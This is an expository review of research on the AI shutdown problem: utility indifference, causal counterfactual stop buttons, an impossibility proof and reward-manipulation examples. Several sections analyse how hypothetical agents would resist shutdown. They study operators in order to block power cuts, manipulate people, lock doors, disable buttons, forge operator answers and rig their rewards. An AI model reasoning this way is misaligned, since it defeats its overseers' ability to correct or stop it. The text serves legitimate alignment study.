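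Setting $q$ close to 1 gives a version of utility indifference, with the drawbacks of planning as if the button will not be pressed. Setting $q$ to the real probability that the button is not pressed gives Olah and Taylor's proposal. Taylor used $q = 0.5$.

### Evidence upstream of the button

In the workshop, the causes run as follows, with the arrow that do() removes marked by an X.

```
agent's conduct --> operator's decision --> hand --X--> button --> payoff
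                            |
                            +--> forecast

fault in the stop routine -----------------------------------> payoff
shelf that holds the part -----------------------------------> payoff
```

The forecast is connected to the payoff only through the operator's decision, the hand and the button. Once do() has cut the link from the hand to the button,

$$P(\text{forecast} \mid do(\text{press})) = P(\text{forecast} \mid do(\text{no press})) = P(\text{forecast}).$$

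Whatever the forecast is, the agent keeps the weights $q$ and $1-q$ and ranks its jobs as before. Seeing the operator's hand an inch above the button makes no difference either, because the hand is also upstream of the button. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which independently proposes the same design, notes that the agent will ignore a hand moving towards the button and switch off only once it sees the press.

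At equal weights the prices are these.

| Evidence | Score without it | Score with it | Price to this agent | Price to the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Stop test | −1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shelf report | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Seeing the button before choosing a job | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |

The long job scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and the short job scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the agent does the short job with or without a forecast. If it can delay the choice until the button has settled, it does the long job when the button is up and the short job when it is down, which scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The delay is therefore worth up to 2 points to the agent. Taylor also noticed this incentive to delay, and expected the agent to gather resources before the button settles and leave important decisions until afterwards.

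An ordinary agent values an accurate forecast as much as a look at the button, because either one tells it whether the operator presses. A causally indifferent agent is uncertain about the button's state but treats that state as having no causes it could study, so it can learn which utility function counts only by observing the button itself. It would therefore give up 2 units of utility to wait for that observation, but ignore an equally accurate warning from the operator that it could get without giving up anything.

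Better weights don't fix this. With $q = 0.8$, the true chance that the operator doesn't press the button, the shelf report is worth 4 and the delay 3.2, the same as for the ordinary agent, but the forecast is still worth 0. With $q = 0.9$ and no chance to wait, the agent prefers the long job (7 against 5.4) and starts it even when the operator is about to press the button.

The stop test recovers its value because a faulty routine affects the payoff without going through the operator's decision. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* has a similar case, in which a broken circuit breaker disables the stop button. An agent certain that nobody will press the button sees no value in repairing the breaker. With the button's state fixed at fifty-fifty, the agent will give up a little payoff to repair it. (It also has no strong reason to avoid pressing the button, so it may step on one left on the floor.)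 How much it will give up depends on the designers' choice of $q$. The workshop's stop test is worth 0.7 as long as the weight on a press is at least one sixth. Below that, the test's value falls, reaching 0 at a weight of 0.05. These values don't depend on how often the operator actually presses.

A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* considered ignoring the forecast a defect. In the commenter's example, a fair coin lands, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and the button then goes down if the coin showed heads. Paperclips are worth something only with the button down, and staples only with it up. If a useful paperclip is worth 6 and a useful staple 4, following the coin would earn 5 on average. The agent instead makes paperclips every time, earns 3 on average, and places no value on seeing the coin. Another commenter replied that this was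 the intended result, because the coin matters only through the button. The first commenter then said that none of the formal designs they knew produced the agent that was missing, one that responds to signs of a coming press and limits the damage without trying to influence the press.

The agent also learns nothing about the operator's reasons from the press. Suppose a fire has probability 0.01, the operator always presses the button when there is one, and the overall probability of a press is 0.2. An observer who sees the press should raise the probability of fire to 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05. The causally indifferent agent assumes a hidden mechanism pulled the button down, so it leaves the probability at 0.01. If an inspection lowers utility by 1 and an undetected fire lowers it by 50, an ordinary agent would inspect before shutting down, but the indifferent agent would not.

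### Bad bets

Taylor objected that the agent in this design cares only about the cases in which the die overrides the button. In those cases the button has nothing to do with what people want or do, so the agent will accept bets that would make sense only if the button were always unrelated to them.

An agent might be offered a bet that pays 3 if the operator pushes and the button stays up, or if the button goes down without a push. Otherwise the agent loses 1. Both of its utility functions count the money. The operator pushes with probability 0.2. If the agent gives equal weight to the button being up and down, it calculates the chance of a mismatch as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 and values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. It accepts and almost always loses 1, because the button almost always matches what the operator does. If the weight on the button staying up is $q = 0.8$, the calculated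 chance of a mismatch is 0.32, and the agent still values the bet at 0.28.

Even after reading a log of ten thousand presses in which the button followed the hand every time, the agent would take the same bet again. It would pay nothing for the log, because the log describes how the button behaves when the die lands on ∅. Anyone with ordinary beliefs could keep winning money from it. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* now opens with a note calling the design obsolete because it won't make correct side bets about the button.

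### When the button sticks

Taylor's other objection concerns people who push the button and find that it doesn't move. They will try to stop the agent by other means, which Taylor illustrates with bombs. Half of the agent's utility comes from the cases in which the button sticks, and in some of these the operator did push it. The agent therefore prefers plans that keep people from resisting afterwards, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. Designers could tell people to do nothing if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic. (The 2010 version had a similar weakness, since Armstrong's AI would worry about what an alarmed observer did after a failed detonation.)

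This gives the agent a reason to study its operator. Suppose that an operator whose button sticks will cut the power, and is equally likely to do so at the fuse box or by calling the power company. Suppose also that losing power lowers U_N by 10. At equal weights, the agent expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 from power cuts. If it can block one of the two routes without losing utility, guessing the route saves 0.5 on average and knowing it saves 1, so the agent would give up to 0.5 in expected utility to learn what the operator does when the button fails.

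Even the forecast becomes valuable to the agent when it can help defeat the operator's backup plan. Suppose the agent knows the route and loses 0.3 in utility by blocking it. Without a forecast, it always blocks the route, for a net gain of 0.7. With one, it blocks only when the operator is going to push the button, which has a probability of 0.2. Its average loss from blocking is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and its net gain is 0.94. The forecast is therefore worth 0.24 to the agent, although the same warning would be worth nothing to it as a way to wind down its work safely.

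According to Taylor, both objections arise because the agent ignores the case where the die lands on ∅, which has nearly all the probability. Taylor thought a solution without a causal counterfactual would be better, but wasn't sure one existed.

### Scoring both branches on the same observation

One reader of the 2015 paper proposed a formula that leaves the agent's beliefs about the button alone. Let $o$ be everything the agent observes between its first action $a_1$ and its second action $a_2$, and let Press be the set of observations that count as a press. Then

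$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases} q\,U_N(a_1,o,a_2)+(1-q)\max_b U_S(a_1,o,b) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press},\\[4pt] (1-q)\,U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+q\max_b U_N(a_1,o,b) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}.\end{cases}$$

In each line only one term depends on $a_2$, so the agent pursues $U_N$ if there was no press and shuts down if there was. The other term is by then a constant, equal to the best the agent could have done under the other utility function after the same observation. If the agent chooses the best $a_2$, both lines equal $q \max_b U_N + (1-q)\max_b U_S$. So the agent is indifferent to whether an observation counts as a press, though it may still care what the observation contains.

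That difference stops the agent from taking the bad bets. The hand and the button agree in the observation, both utility functions include the loss of 1, and the agent declines. The agent can also learn from a press, so after seeing the button go down, it puts the chance of fire at 0.05 and inspects. The values in the workshop example don't change, though. Even after a press, the formula values the long job at 10 under U_N, because it uses what the job would have been worth if the agent had carried on, so the forecast still can't change the choice.

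Taylor's objection about resistance also seems to hold here. To evaluate U_N after a press, the agent has to imagine ignoring the press, in which case the operator would cut the power. The agent again expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1, so it has the same reason to find out how the operator would do this.

The proposer worried that a single weight on U_S relative to U_N would have to work for decisions of every size, since doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling its weight. An agent convinced that it had to take over the world to save it might decide that making its helpers obey the button wasn't worth the risk. A larger weight on U_S would prevent that, but shutdown would then dominate small decisions. The proposer suggested a U_S that penalises large failures of obedience more heavily.

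The discussion also produced a causal version of the formula and a way to exploit it. This version intervenes on a separate variable that records whether the observation counts as a press. Suppose the operator will certainly push, and someone offers to take 1 from the agent now and return 2 if the operator doesn't push. The agent refuses, because the operator still pushes when the agent imagines the variable set to "no press". But if the offer is to return 2 if the variable is "no press", the agent accepts and loses 1. One suggested fix, which its author called "horribly hacky", was to have the agent assume that nobody could act on the variable.

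### Moving the cut to the operator's wishes

*Stop button* intervenes one step earlier, on whether a human tries to press the button. The agent's utility is the sum of two terms. The first measures whether the agent would stop if an intervention made a human try to press the button, and the second measures how well it would do its normal task if no human tried. The post describes this as a fixed 50 percent uncertainty about whether the agent should stop, which is resolved by evidence of whether people want to press the button.

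The link from the hand to the button is now intact, so the agent wants the button to work and wants to know whether anyone is reaching for it. In the workshop example, a forecast based on the operator's intention would be worth 2 at equal weights, the same as seeing the button. A forecast based on what will alarm the operator would still be worth nothing, because the alarm's cause is connected to the payoff only through the arrow that the intervention has cut.

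*Stop button* concedes that the agent may go too far and "build an elaborate system to observe whether people want to press the stop button". The agent also wants to keep people alive, possibly in terrible conditions, because the dead can't show a wish to press it. It has no incentive to connect the same button to the plans it sets in motion or the helpers it delegates to. Gathering more evidence doesn't always make the agent safer. A critic pointed out that if the normal task is worth much more than stopping, the agent will want to be very sure before it stops, and may disable a button that would stop it sooner.

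The longest objection concerns cases where the agent itself causes people to want to press the button. People see it preparing something terrible and rush to the button, but the agent locks the doors because it reasons that their wish has ordinary causes and that its utility concerns only wishes that come from an intervention. The proposed solution is to train the agent in simulations that insert the wish to press at various points, often after the agent has already done something alarming. The agent would have no way to tell an inserted wish from a natural one, and locking the doors would score badly whenever the wish was present. A critic doubted that such training would carry over to a world where people's wishes depend on what the agent does. This seems the weakest point of the proposal, because it relies on the hope that a trained agent will fail to notice the difference between inserted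 and natural wishes, rather than on a property of the objective.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* applies the intervention within an agent made of two subagents, one for each utility function, that must agree on every action. John Wentworth, who proposed the design, was asked about the asteroid problem and replied that the do() operations prevent it, because the agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press. For the same reason, neither subagent has any use for a forecast of whether the button will be pressed.

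### A known tweak

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, still describes the problem as unsolved. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces MIRI's 2025 account, in which successive fixes fail for different reasons. The last fix described is equivalent to having the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Armstrong's indifference "plus a known tweak" fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions.

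In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice's button is pressed, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay is adjusted for the difference in walking time from wherever he is at that moment. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10. Because the compensation is based on Bob's actual position, he can't gain by arranging a press after bad luck, so he has no reason to interfere with the button.

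The commenter adds that Bob wouldn't spend an extra minute on a route that passed close to both places. This is the same neglect of shutdown that the 2015 agent shows, and it leads to the same prices for the three reports. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the problem includes. MIRI asks for an agent that keeps its switching code and installs the same button in the robots it builds, and Bob would do neither if it took him a minute.

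### Why no design can have both

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* explains why fixing the bets tends to undermine the indifference. Let $E$ be the event to which the agent should be indifferent, such as a button press, and let $A$ and $B$ be any two actions. The proof uses two conditions.

- **Sane pure bets:** if $P(E \mid A) = P(E \mid B)$ and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid A] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid B]$, the agent prefers $A$.
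- **Weak indifference:** if $\mathbb{E}[U \mid A, E] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid B, E]$ and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid A, \neg E] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid B, \neg E]$, the agent prefers $A$.

An agent that violates weak indifference will accept less utility, whether or not $E$ happens, in order to make $E$ more or less likely. If $E$ is the press of a shutdown button, the agent will sacrifice utility to cause or prevent the press.

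The proof uses an example in which Northland and Southland are at war. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries, carrying a bet on which side will win. The courier talks the king there into surrendering, so the country he visits usually loses. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to, bet is on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
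|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, Northland (NN) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland, Southland (NS) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland, Southland (SS) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland, Northland (SN) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

NS and NN give Northland the same chance, so the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer NS to NN. SS beats NS whichever country wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer SS to NS. By the same two steps, it must prefer SN to SS and NN to SN, which makes its preferences circular. A problem like this exists for every utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so no agent can satisfy both conditions in all situations without circular preferences.

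The designs fail in different ways. Suppose a Southland victory represents a button press, and U_N and U_S both have the payoffs in the table. Taylor's agent, with equal weights, scores NN and SS at 0.5 and the other two options at 0.4. It therefore chooses NN or SS, and its true expected payoff is 0.1 when it could have had 0.8. An agent like Bob plans as if Northland will win, so it chooses NN and also has a true expected payoff of 0.1. The agent that scores both branches on the same observation bets sensibly, choosing NS or SN and getting its 0.8. But it prefers NS to SS, which means it would pay the courier's fee for his influence on the war. Similarly, if it had bet on the button, it would have a reason to interfere with it.

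Commenters on the proof mostly objected to its conditions. One suggested that the agent should care only about what happens while its switch is on and choose between bets on that basis, which removes the circularity. The proof's author replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will switch it off. The commenter's reason for accepting something like this was that they did not want an AI to make contingency plans for doing well after a shutdown.

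Another commenter proposed tossing a coin between NS and SN, which earns 0.8 and on balance favours neither country. This gives the agent a defensible choice in this one problem, but the circle among the four original actions remains. If one bet earned slightly more than the other, the agent would again have to choose between utility and neutrality.

A third commenter rejected sane pure bets. An AI that aims to raise human intelligence could run careful trials, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people love the AI. Neither plan is likely to lead to a button press, and the virus works sooner, so the condition favours the virus. The commenter's alternative, "causal utility mixing", weights $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(a), do(\text{no press})]$ and $\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(a), do(\text{press})]$ by constants, which makes it the same as Taylor's objective. The example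 is a good argument against the condition but a weaker one for the alternative, because the virus still earns more under U_N when an intervention keeps the button unpressed. The agent rejects the virus only if U_S assigns low utility to shutting down after the virus is released.

A further reply questioned whether indifference is desirable, because a shutdown can be evidence of low utility. An agent that reasons with do(press) can't use that evidence, since it assumes the press had no cause.

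## One robot under several reward designs

The causally indifferent agent ignores evidence that affects its payoff only through the button. Other indifference designs ignore other things, and the differences are easier to see when all the designs are given the same job. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies several designs to one robot, which works at a concert venue and can check customers' ages. The robot should not manipulate who gets a wristband, so the wristband has the role that the shutdown button has elsewhere.

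### The robot at the door

Half of the customers are old enough to drink. The robot sees whether a customer looks old enough, and this appearance matches the truth two times in three. It can then give the customer a wristband, withhold one, or ask for ID. An ID check always shows the customer's true age, and the robot then gives a wristband only if the customer is old enough.

A human also checks 1 percent of customers at random. If the robot got the wristband wrong, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it sees who has a wristband and decides whether to serve them.

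The robot has two rewards. Let $I_p$ equal 1 if the human penalises the robot and 0 otherwise. Define $I_i$ in the same way for the robot asking for ID, $I_d$ for the customer getting a drink, and $I_w$ for the customer having a wristband. The assessment reward and the drinks reward are

$$R_a = -I_p - I_i, \qquad R_d(X_w) = I_d(2I_w - 1).$$

The second pays 1 for a drink served to someone with a wristband and −1 for a drink served to someone without.

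Each reward works well alone (Proposition 6). Under $R_a$ the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough. It is wrong a third of the time, and the human catches 1 percent of its errors, so it loses 1/300 on average, far less than the 1 it would lose by asking for ID. Under $R_d$ it serves exactly the people with wristbands.

When its reward is the sum of the two, the robot gives everyone a wristband. The human catches an error with probability 1/200, in which case the robot loses 1 and sells nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 at the bar, so its average score is 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99. If the robot judged customers by their looks instead, half of them would get a wristband, and its average score would be 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.497.

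The robot can do this because its own choices change the probability of a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if, after any history $h$, its expected probability is the same under every policy:

$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for all } h, \pi, \pi'.$$

The robot can rig the wristband but not the customer's age. Each proposed repair replaces the wristband in the reward with something the robot can't rig. But unriggability restricts only averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still manipulate its reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded for losing, which is easier than winning. The condition still holds because the player is still equally likely to want white or black to win.

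### What would have happened under a default policy

The first repair, the policy counterfactual, makes the reward depend on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had followed some fixed default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible starting state $s$, the designers calculate how likely the event $X$ would be under $\pi_0$. They then average over the starting states, using the probabilities that the robot's actual history $h$ supports:

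$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0), \qquad R(Y) = I_Y R_0 + (1 - I_Y) R_1.$$

The robot's policy appears nowhere in $I_Y$, so $Y$ is unriggable.

At the venue, the default policy is to ask everyone for ID. Under that policy, a customer would have a wristband if and only if they were old enough, so $I_Y(h)$ is the probability that the customer is old enough, given what the robot has seen. The default policy would do badly, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, but the robot never has to follow it. By Proposition 9, a robot with reward $R_a + R_d(Y)$ gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are old enough, and to nobody else.

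The proof uses Good's theorem that free information never hurts a Bayesian agent. Suppose a customer looks old enough. If the robot gives a wristband and the human takes it away, the robot learns the customer's age in time to refuse the drink. If the robot withholds the wristband, nothing it could see later would stop it from serving. Giving the wristband is therefore better by 2/300. Half of that gain comes from a lower risk of a penalty and half from the information.

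In the workshop example, this design can preserve all three values that the ordinary agent places on information. The agent can't influence the button, so a press under the default policy is the same event as an actual press. The design preserves these values only if the model puts the operator's decision in the starting state. The formula averages over later chance events, so if the model treats the decision as one of them, $I_Y$ stays at 0.2 whatever the forecast shows, and the forecast is worth nothing to the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the definition depends on the specific model, and that designers can substitute another model that is equivalent for the agent.

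The design has a more serious drawback for shutdown. As Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge, it is no use to people who want $X$ to give them control in the actual world. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing, and the operator presses the button because the agent is doing something alarming. The operator wouldn't have pressed it under the default policy, so the agent carries on. It would pay to learn what the operator would have done about a harmless agent, but not to learn what the operator thinks of its actual conduct. (Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes a related substitution, rewarding each action as though the agent had refused any change to its goal.)

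### Cases that the robot cannot affect

The causal counterfactual keeps the actual event in control. It uses two unriggable events, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, and the reward

$$R_{\text{causal}} = R_0\,I_{Y_0} + R_1\,I_{Y_1}.$$

At every point, $Y_1$ must be no more likely than $X$ would be under the policy that makes $X$ least likely. Likewise, $Y_0$ must be no more likely than the absence of $X$ would be under the policy that makes that absence least likely. $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ must also each be independent of their corresponding reward, and at least one of them must always remain possible. If the agent sees that $X$ is certain, $Y_0$ has probability zero, so only the second term is left and the agent maximises $R_1$. If it sees that $X$ can't happen, it maximises $R_0$.

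Here $X$ is the customer's having no wristband. $Y_0$ is the event that the human checks the customer and finds a valid ID, and $Y_1$ is the event that the human checks and finds none. In both cases the human settles who has a wristband, whatever the robot did, so the spot check has the same function as Taylor's hidden die. The reward is

$$R_a + I_d\,(I_{Y_0} - I_{Y_1}).$$

A drink now affects the robot's score only if the human checked the customer. The robot learns of a check only when it gets a penalty, because a human who finds the right wristband changes nothing. It therefore treats every wristband as though a human had confirmed it, and serves anyone who has one. At the door, the robot can't change the probability of $Y_0$ or $Y_1$, so it gives out wristbands based on customers' appearance, to avoid penalties. It behaves the same way under the policy counterfactual (Proposition 12).

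### Disbelief as a constant reward

The last repair makes the robot behave as if some unriggable event $Z$ could never happen. The designers don't have to give it a false belief. They can give it a constant reward $c$ whenever $Z$ happens:

$$R' = I_Z\,c + (1 - I_Z)\,R.$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this with a coin toss. An agent that thinks heads is impossible will bet on tails at any odds. An agent with accurate beliefs will do the same if it gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet can't change its reward in that case.

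Theorem 13 makes this general. Write $V_{\neg Z}(R,\pi,h)$ for the reward that an agent expects from policy $\pi$ after history $h$ if it has ruled out $Z$. The agent with accurate beliefs and reward $R'$ expects

$$V(R',\pi,h) = c\,I_Z(h) + I_{\neg Z}(h)\,V_{\neg Z}(R,\pi,h).$$

Because $Z$ is unriggable, neither $I_Z(h)$ nor $I_{\neg Z}(h)$ depends on the policy. They add a constant and rescale the rest, so both agents rank policies in the same order. If the agent could influence $Z$, it would have a reason to cause $Z$ when $c$ was high and prevent it when $c$ was low.

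A fact that matters only when $Z$ happens therefore has no value to this agent, because nothing it does with the fact can change its reward. A forecast that only predicts whether $Z$ will happen is worthless too. If the agent learns that $Z$ won't happen, it keeps the plan it already had, and if it learns that $Z$ will happen, every plan earns the same reward.

If $Z$ is the button press in the workshop, the forecast and the stop test are worth 0 and the shelf report is worth 5, as they are with a compensatory reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes ignorance of a shutdown as equivalent to indifference "in a certain sense", and the matching values support this for behaviour before the press. After the press, the compensated agent still maximises U_S and shuts down, whereas an agent with a constant reward has no reason to do anything in particular,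 including shut down.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies the same technique to a system that answers questions. The system's reward is zero except on the rare occasions when an automated checker scores its answer and people don't see it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, the system therefore gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it, which removes its incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. It also has no incentive to learn how its readers will react.

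It is less clear whether a constant reward is safer than a false belief. *Utility vs Probability*, a forum post, shows that doubling an agent's utilities in every world where $X$ happens has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of $X$, provided that the agent can't influence $X$. Effective disbelief is the extreme case, with a multiplier of zero. When a commenter asked for a situation in which the two methods lead to different behaviour, the post's author had none and admitted that changing the utilities had just felt safer. The author later suggested that someone who changes one probability must also keep the related probabilities consistent. The commenter replied that doubling the probability of each world containing $X$ does this automatically, as ordinary evidence for $X$ would.

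The commenter seems to be right except when the agent gives $Z$ a probability of exactly zero. If $Z$ then happens, the agent has to divide by zero, as Armstrong's AI did after ruling out a failed detonation. An agent with a constant reward and accurate beliefs doesn't have this problem, though nothing it does can increase its reward.

### What an ID check is worth

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, an ID check subtracts 1 from the robot's score, and they show that the robot never checks. They don't say how small this penalty would have to be for the robot to check. The figures below come from a calculation made for this article, using their model without the penalty. Each is the difference between the robot's best score with a check and its best score without one.

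| Reward | Score without a check | Score with a free check | Worth of a check | Checks at price 1 | Checks at price 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | −1/300 | 0 | 1/300 | No | No |
| Assessment plus drinks (naive) | 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.49 | No | No |
| Policy counterfactual | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Causal counterfactual | 1/600 | 1/200 | 1/300 | No | No |
| Effective disbelief | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | No | Yes |

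The scores are averages over all customers, except for effective disbelief. In that case, $Z$ is the event that the human does *not* check the customer, and the scores cover only the customers the human checks, because the robot considers only those.

The naive robot refuses even a free check, because the check also puts the correct wristband on the customer, which loses the robot 0.49. If someone told it the customer's age instead, the information would be worth exactly 0, because even a customer known to be too young brings in 0.98 with a wristband and nothing without one. Good's theorem doesn't cover the check, because gathering the information changes something the robot cares about. For the other four rewards, being told the age would be worth as much as the check.

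Under the policy counterfactual, when a customer looks old enough, the robot gives them a wristband and serves a drink. It gains 1 with probability 2/3. With probability 1/3 the customer is too young and the robot loses 1, either by serving the drink or through the human's penalty, so its expected reward is 1/3. With a free check, it serves only customers who are old enough, and its expected reward rises to 2/3. When a customer looks too young, the expected reward is 0 without a check and 1/3 with one. The check is therefore worth 1/3 in both cases, mostly because it lets the robot serve the right customers.

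Under the causal counterfactual, the robot already serves the right customers in every case that affects its reward. If the human found a valid ID, the customer has a wristband and the robot serves them; otherwise, the customer has no wristband and the robot refuses. The robot's own check can't improve on this. It only saves the robot from a penalty, which has probability 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300. A check would change who gets a drink only among the other 99 percent of customers, whose wristbands nobody has confirmed, but those drinks don't count towards the robot's reward.

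The robot with effective disbelief also checks only to avoid penalties. But it acts as if the human will check everyone, so it expects a wrong wristband to cost it 1 every time, and looks are wrong a third of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof of Proposition 14 rewrites its reward as

$$-I_p - \tfrac{1}{100}I_i + I_d\,(I_{Y_0} - I_{Y_1}).$$

The disbelieving robot's reward is the causal reward, except that it counts the price of an ID check only for the 1 percent of customers whom the human checks, instead of for every customer. In both designs a check prevents an average loss of 1/300, so the disbelieving robot will accept a price a hundred times higher than the causal robot will.

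Making the robot indifferent to the wristband can therefore leave an ID check almost worthless, or make it worth a hundred times more than it was under the assessment reward, depending on which cases the new reward counts. (A compensatory reward, paid when the robot moves from the door to the bar, would leave the check at 1/300, because until then the robot acts purely on the assessment reward.)

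At a price of 1, the difference has no effect on behaviour. All three repaired robots judge age by appearance, and 33 percent of the drinks they serve go to underage people. At a price of 0.1, the policy counterfactual robot and the effective disbelief robot check everyone and serve nobody underage, while the causal robot still serves 33 percent of its drinks to underage people.

The causal robot also has less incentive to check IDs when the human checks fewer customers, which is when the venue most needs the robot's checks. If the human checks a fraction $k$ of customers, an ID check is worth $k/3$ to the robot. If each check reduces its reward by 0.1, it checks only when the human checks more than 30 percent of customers. Under effective disbelief and the policy counterfactual, a check is worth 1/3 whatever $k$ is. But under effective disbelief, that value comes entirely from the penalty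 for wrong wristbands. Without the penalty, a check would be worth 0 under both effective disbelief and the causal counterfactual, and still 1/3 under the policy counterfactual.

Effective disbelief also depends on the designers choosing the right event. Suppose they instead made the robot disbelieve in the human's checks, by giving it a constant reward whenever the human checks a customer. The robot would act as if nobody would ever catch it, give everyone a wristband and expect to earn 1 from each customer. A free check would lower that to 0.5, so the robot would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid one. A shutdown agent that disbelieves in the button press is similar, because it also ignores the human's intervention.

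## Indifference in an agent that is still learning its values

The robot at the concert venue always knew its reward, even when it couldn't tell how old a customer was. An agent that is still learning its values doesn't yet know which goal to pursue, and its operators may replace its current goal at any time, including with the goal of shutting down. Designers want this agent to accept a change of goal, but also to want to learn which goal is right. Compensation makes the agent accept the change but removes its incentive to learn which goal is right.

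### What an answer about goals is worth

Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference*, a forum post from 2017, considers an agent that is unsure whether it should maximise the utility function $u$ or the utility function $v$. Let $p$ be its probability that $u$ is right, and let $f(p)$ be the expected utility of its best plan:

$$f(p) = \max_a \big( p\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[v \mid a] \big).$$

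Suppose pursuing the right goal yields 10, pursuing the wrong one yields 0, and a hedge between them yields 6 whichever is right. If the two goals are equally likely to be right, pursuing either one has an expected value of 5, so the agent hedges and gets 6. If it could ask its operator first, it would get 10 whatever the answer, so the answer is worth 4. An agent that was already 90 percent sure which goal was right would expect 9 without asking, so the answer would be worth only 1.

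The post proves that $f$ is convex, which means that the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Suppose the agent's probability is $p$, and a piece of evidence will move it either down to $p_1$ or up to $p_2$. A Bayesian agent can't expect evidence to move its probability in a particular direction, so the chance $\lambda$ of ending at $p_1$ must satisfy $\lambda p_1 + (1-\lambda)p_2 = p$. With the evidence, the agent expects

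$$\lambda f(p_1) + (1-\lambda) f(p_2),$$

which is the height at $p$ of the line between the two points. By Good's theorem, free evidence can't lower expected utility, so this height is at least $f(p)$. The gap between the line and the curve is the value of the evidence. A conclusive answer moves $p$ to 0 or 1, where $f$ is 10, and the gap at even odds is 10 − 6 = 4.

An agent can also learn about its values by reflecting on them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* illustrates this with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first they see only a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. After reflecting, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so some ways of sharing are much better than others. An agent that chooses a vague option gets the average value of the ways to carry it out, whereas one that has thought about the details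 can pick the best way. The paper proves that such reflection has strictly positive expected value if the agent is uncertain about the result, does not expect its valuation to rise or fall on average, and its decision to reflect is not evidence about anything else.

### Why the agent also wants to steer the answer

If the right goal is by definition the one the operator names, an agent can make $u$ right by getting the operator to name it. At even odds, a forged answer then raises the agent's expected utility from 6 to 10, just as an honest one does. The agent would give up as much as 4 units of utility to get either answer, and will choose whichever requires giving up less.

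When one goal is easier than the other, the agent prefers to forge the answer. Suppose that pursuing $v$ yields 7 when $v$ is right. An honest answer then leads to 8.5 on average and is worth 2.5, while a guaranteed answer of "$u$" leads to 10 and is worth 4.

A commenter on the post argued that the agent has this incentive because it treats what the human says as the truth about its goal instead of as evidence about it. If the agent thought of button presses as one effect of what is right, it would learn nothing by pressing the buttons itself. The commenter added that nobody knows how to write down the probabilistic model this would require.

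Compensation removes the incentive in a different way. When the agent's utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, it receives

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid u \to u] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid u \to v],$$

where $u \to v$ means that the change goes through and $u \to u$ means that it fails. In the example, the agent starts with an even mixture of the two goals and expects 6. Once it hears an answer, it expects 10 from the goal it has been given, but the correction is 6 − 10 = −4, which brings it back to 6. The curve is now flat. The agent expects 6 whatever the answer is and whether or not it is honest, so it will give up nothing to hear an answer or to forge one.

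Armstrong looked for a compromise that would use compensation only to make the two goals equally attractive, at 10 each instead of 10 and 7. The agent would then no longer prefer one answer, but would still do better with an answer than without one. Armstrong reported many problems with this idea and could not get it to work. Even if it worked, the agent could still forge an answer when that took less effort than asking.

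### Compensation based on the agent's own estimates

The agent itself estimates both expectations in the correction. *Double indifference is better indifference* points out that an agent that expects its goal to change can therefore gain by distorting its estimates.

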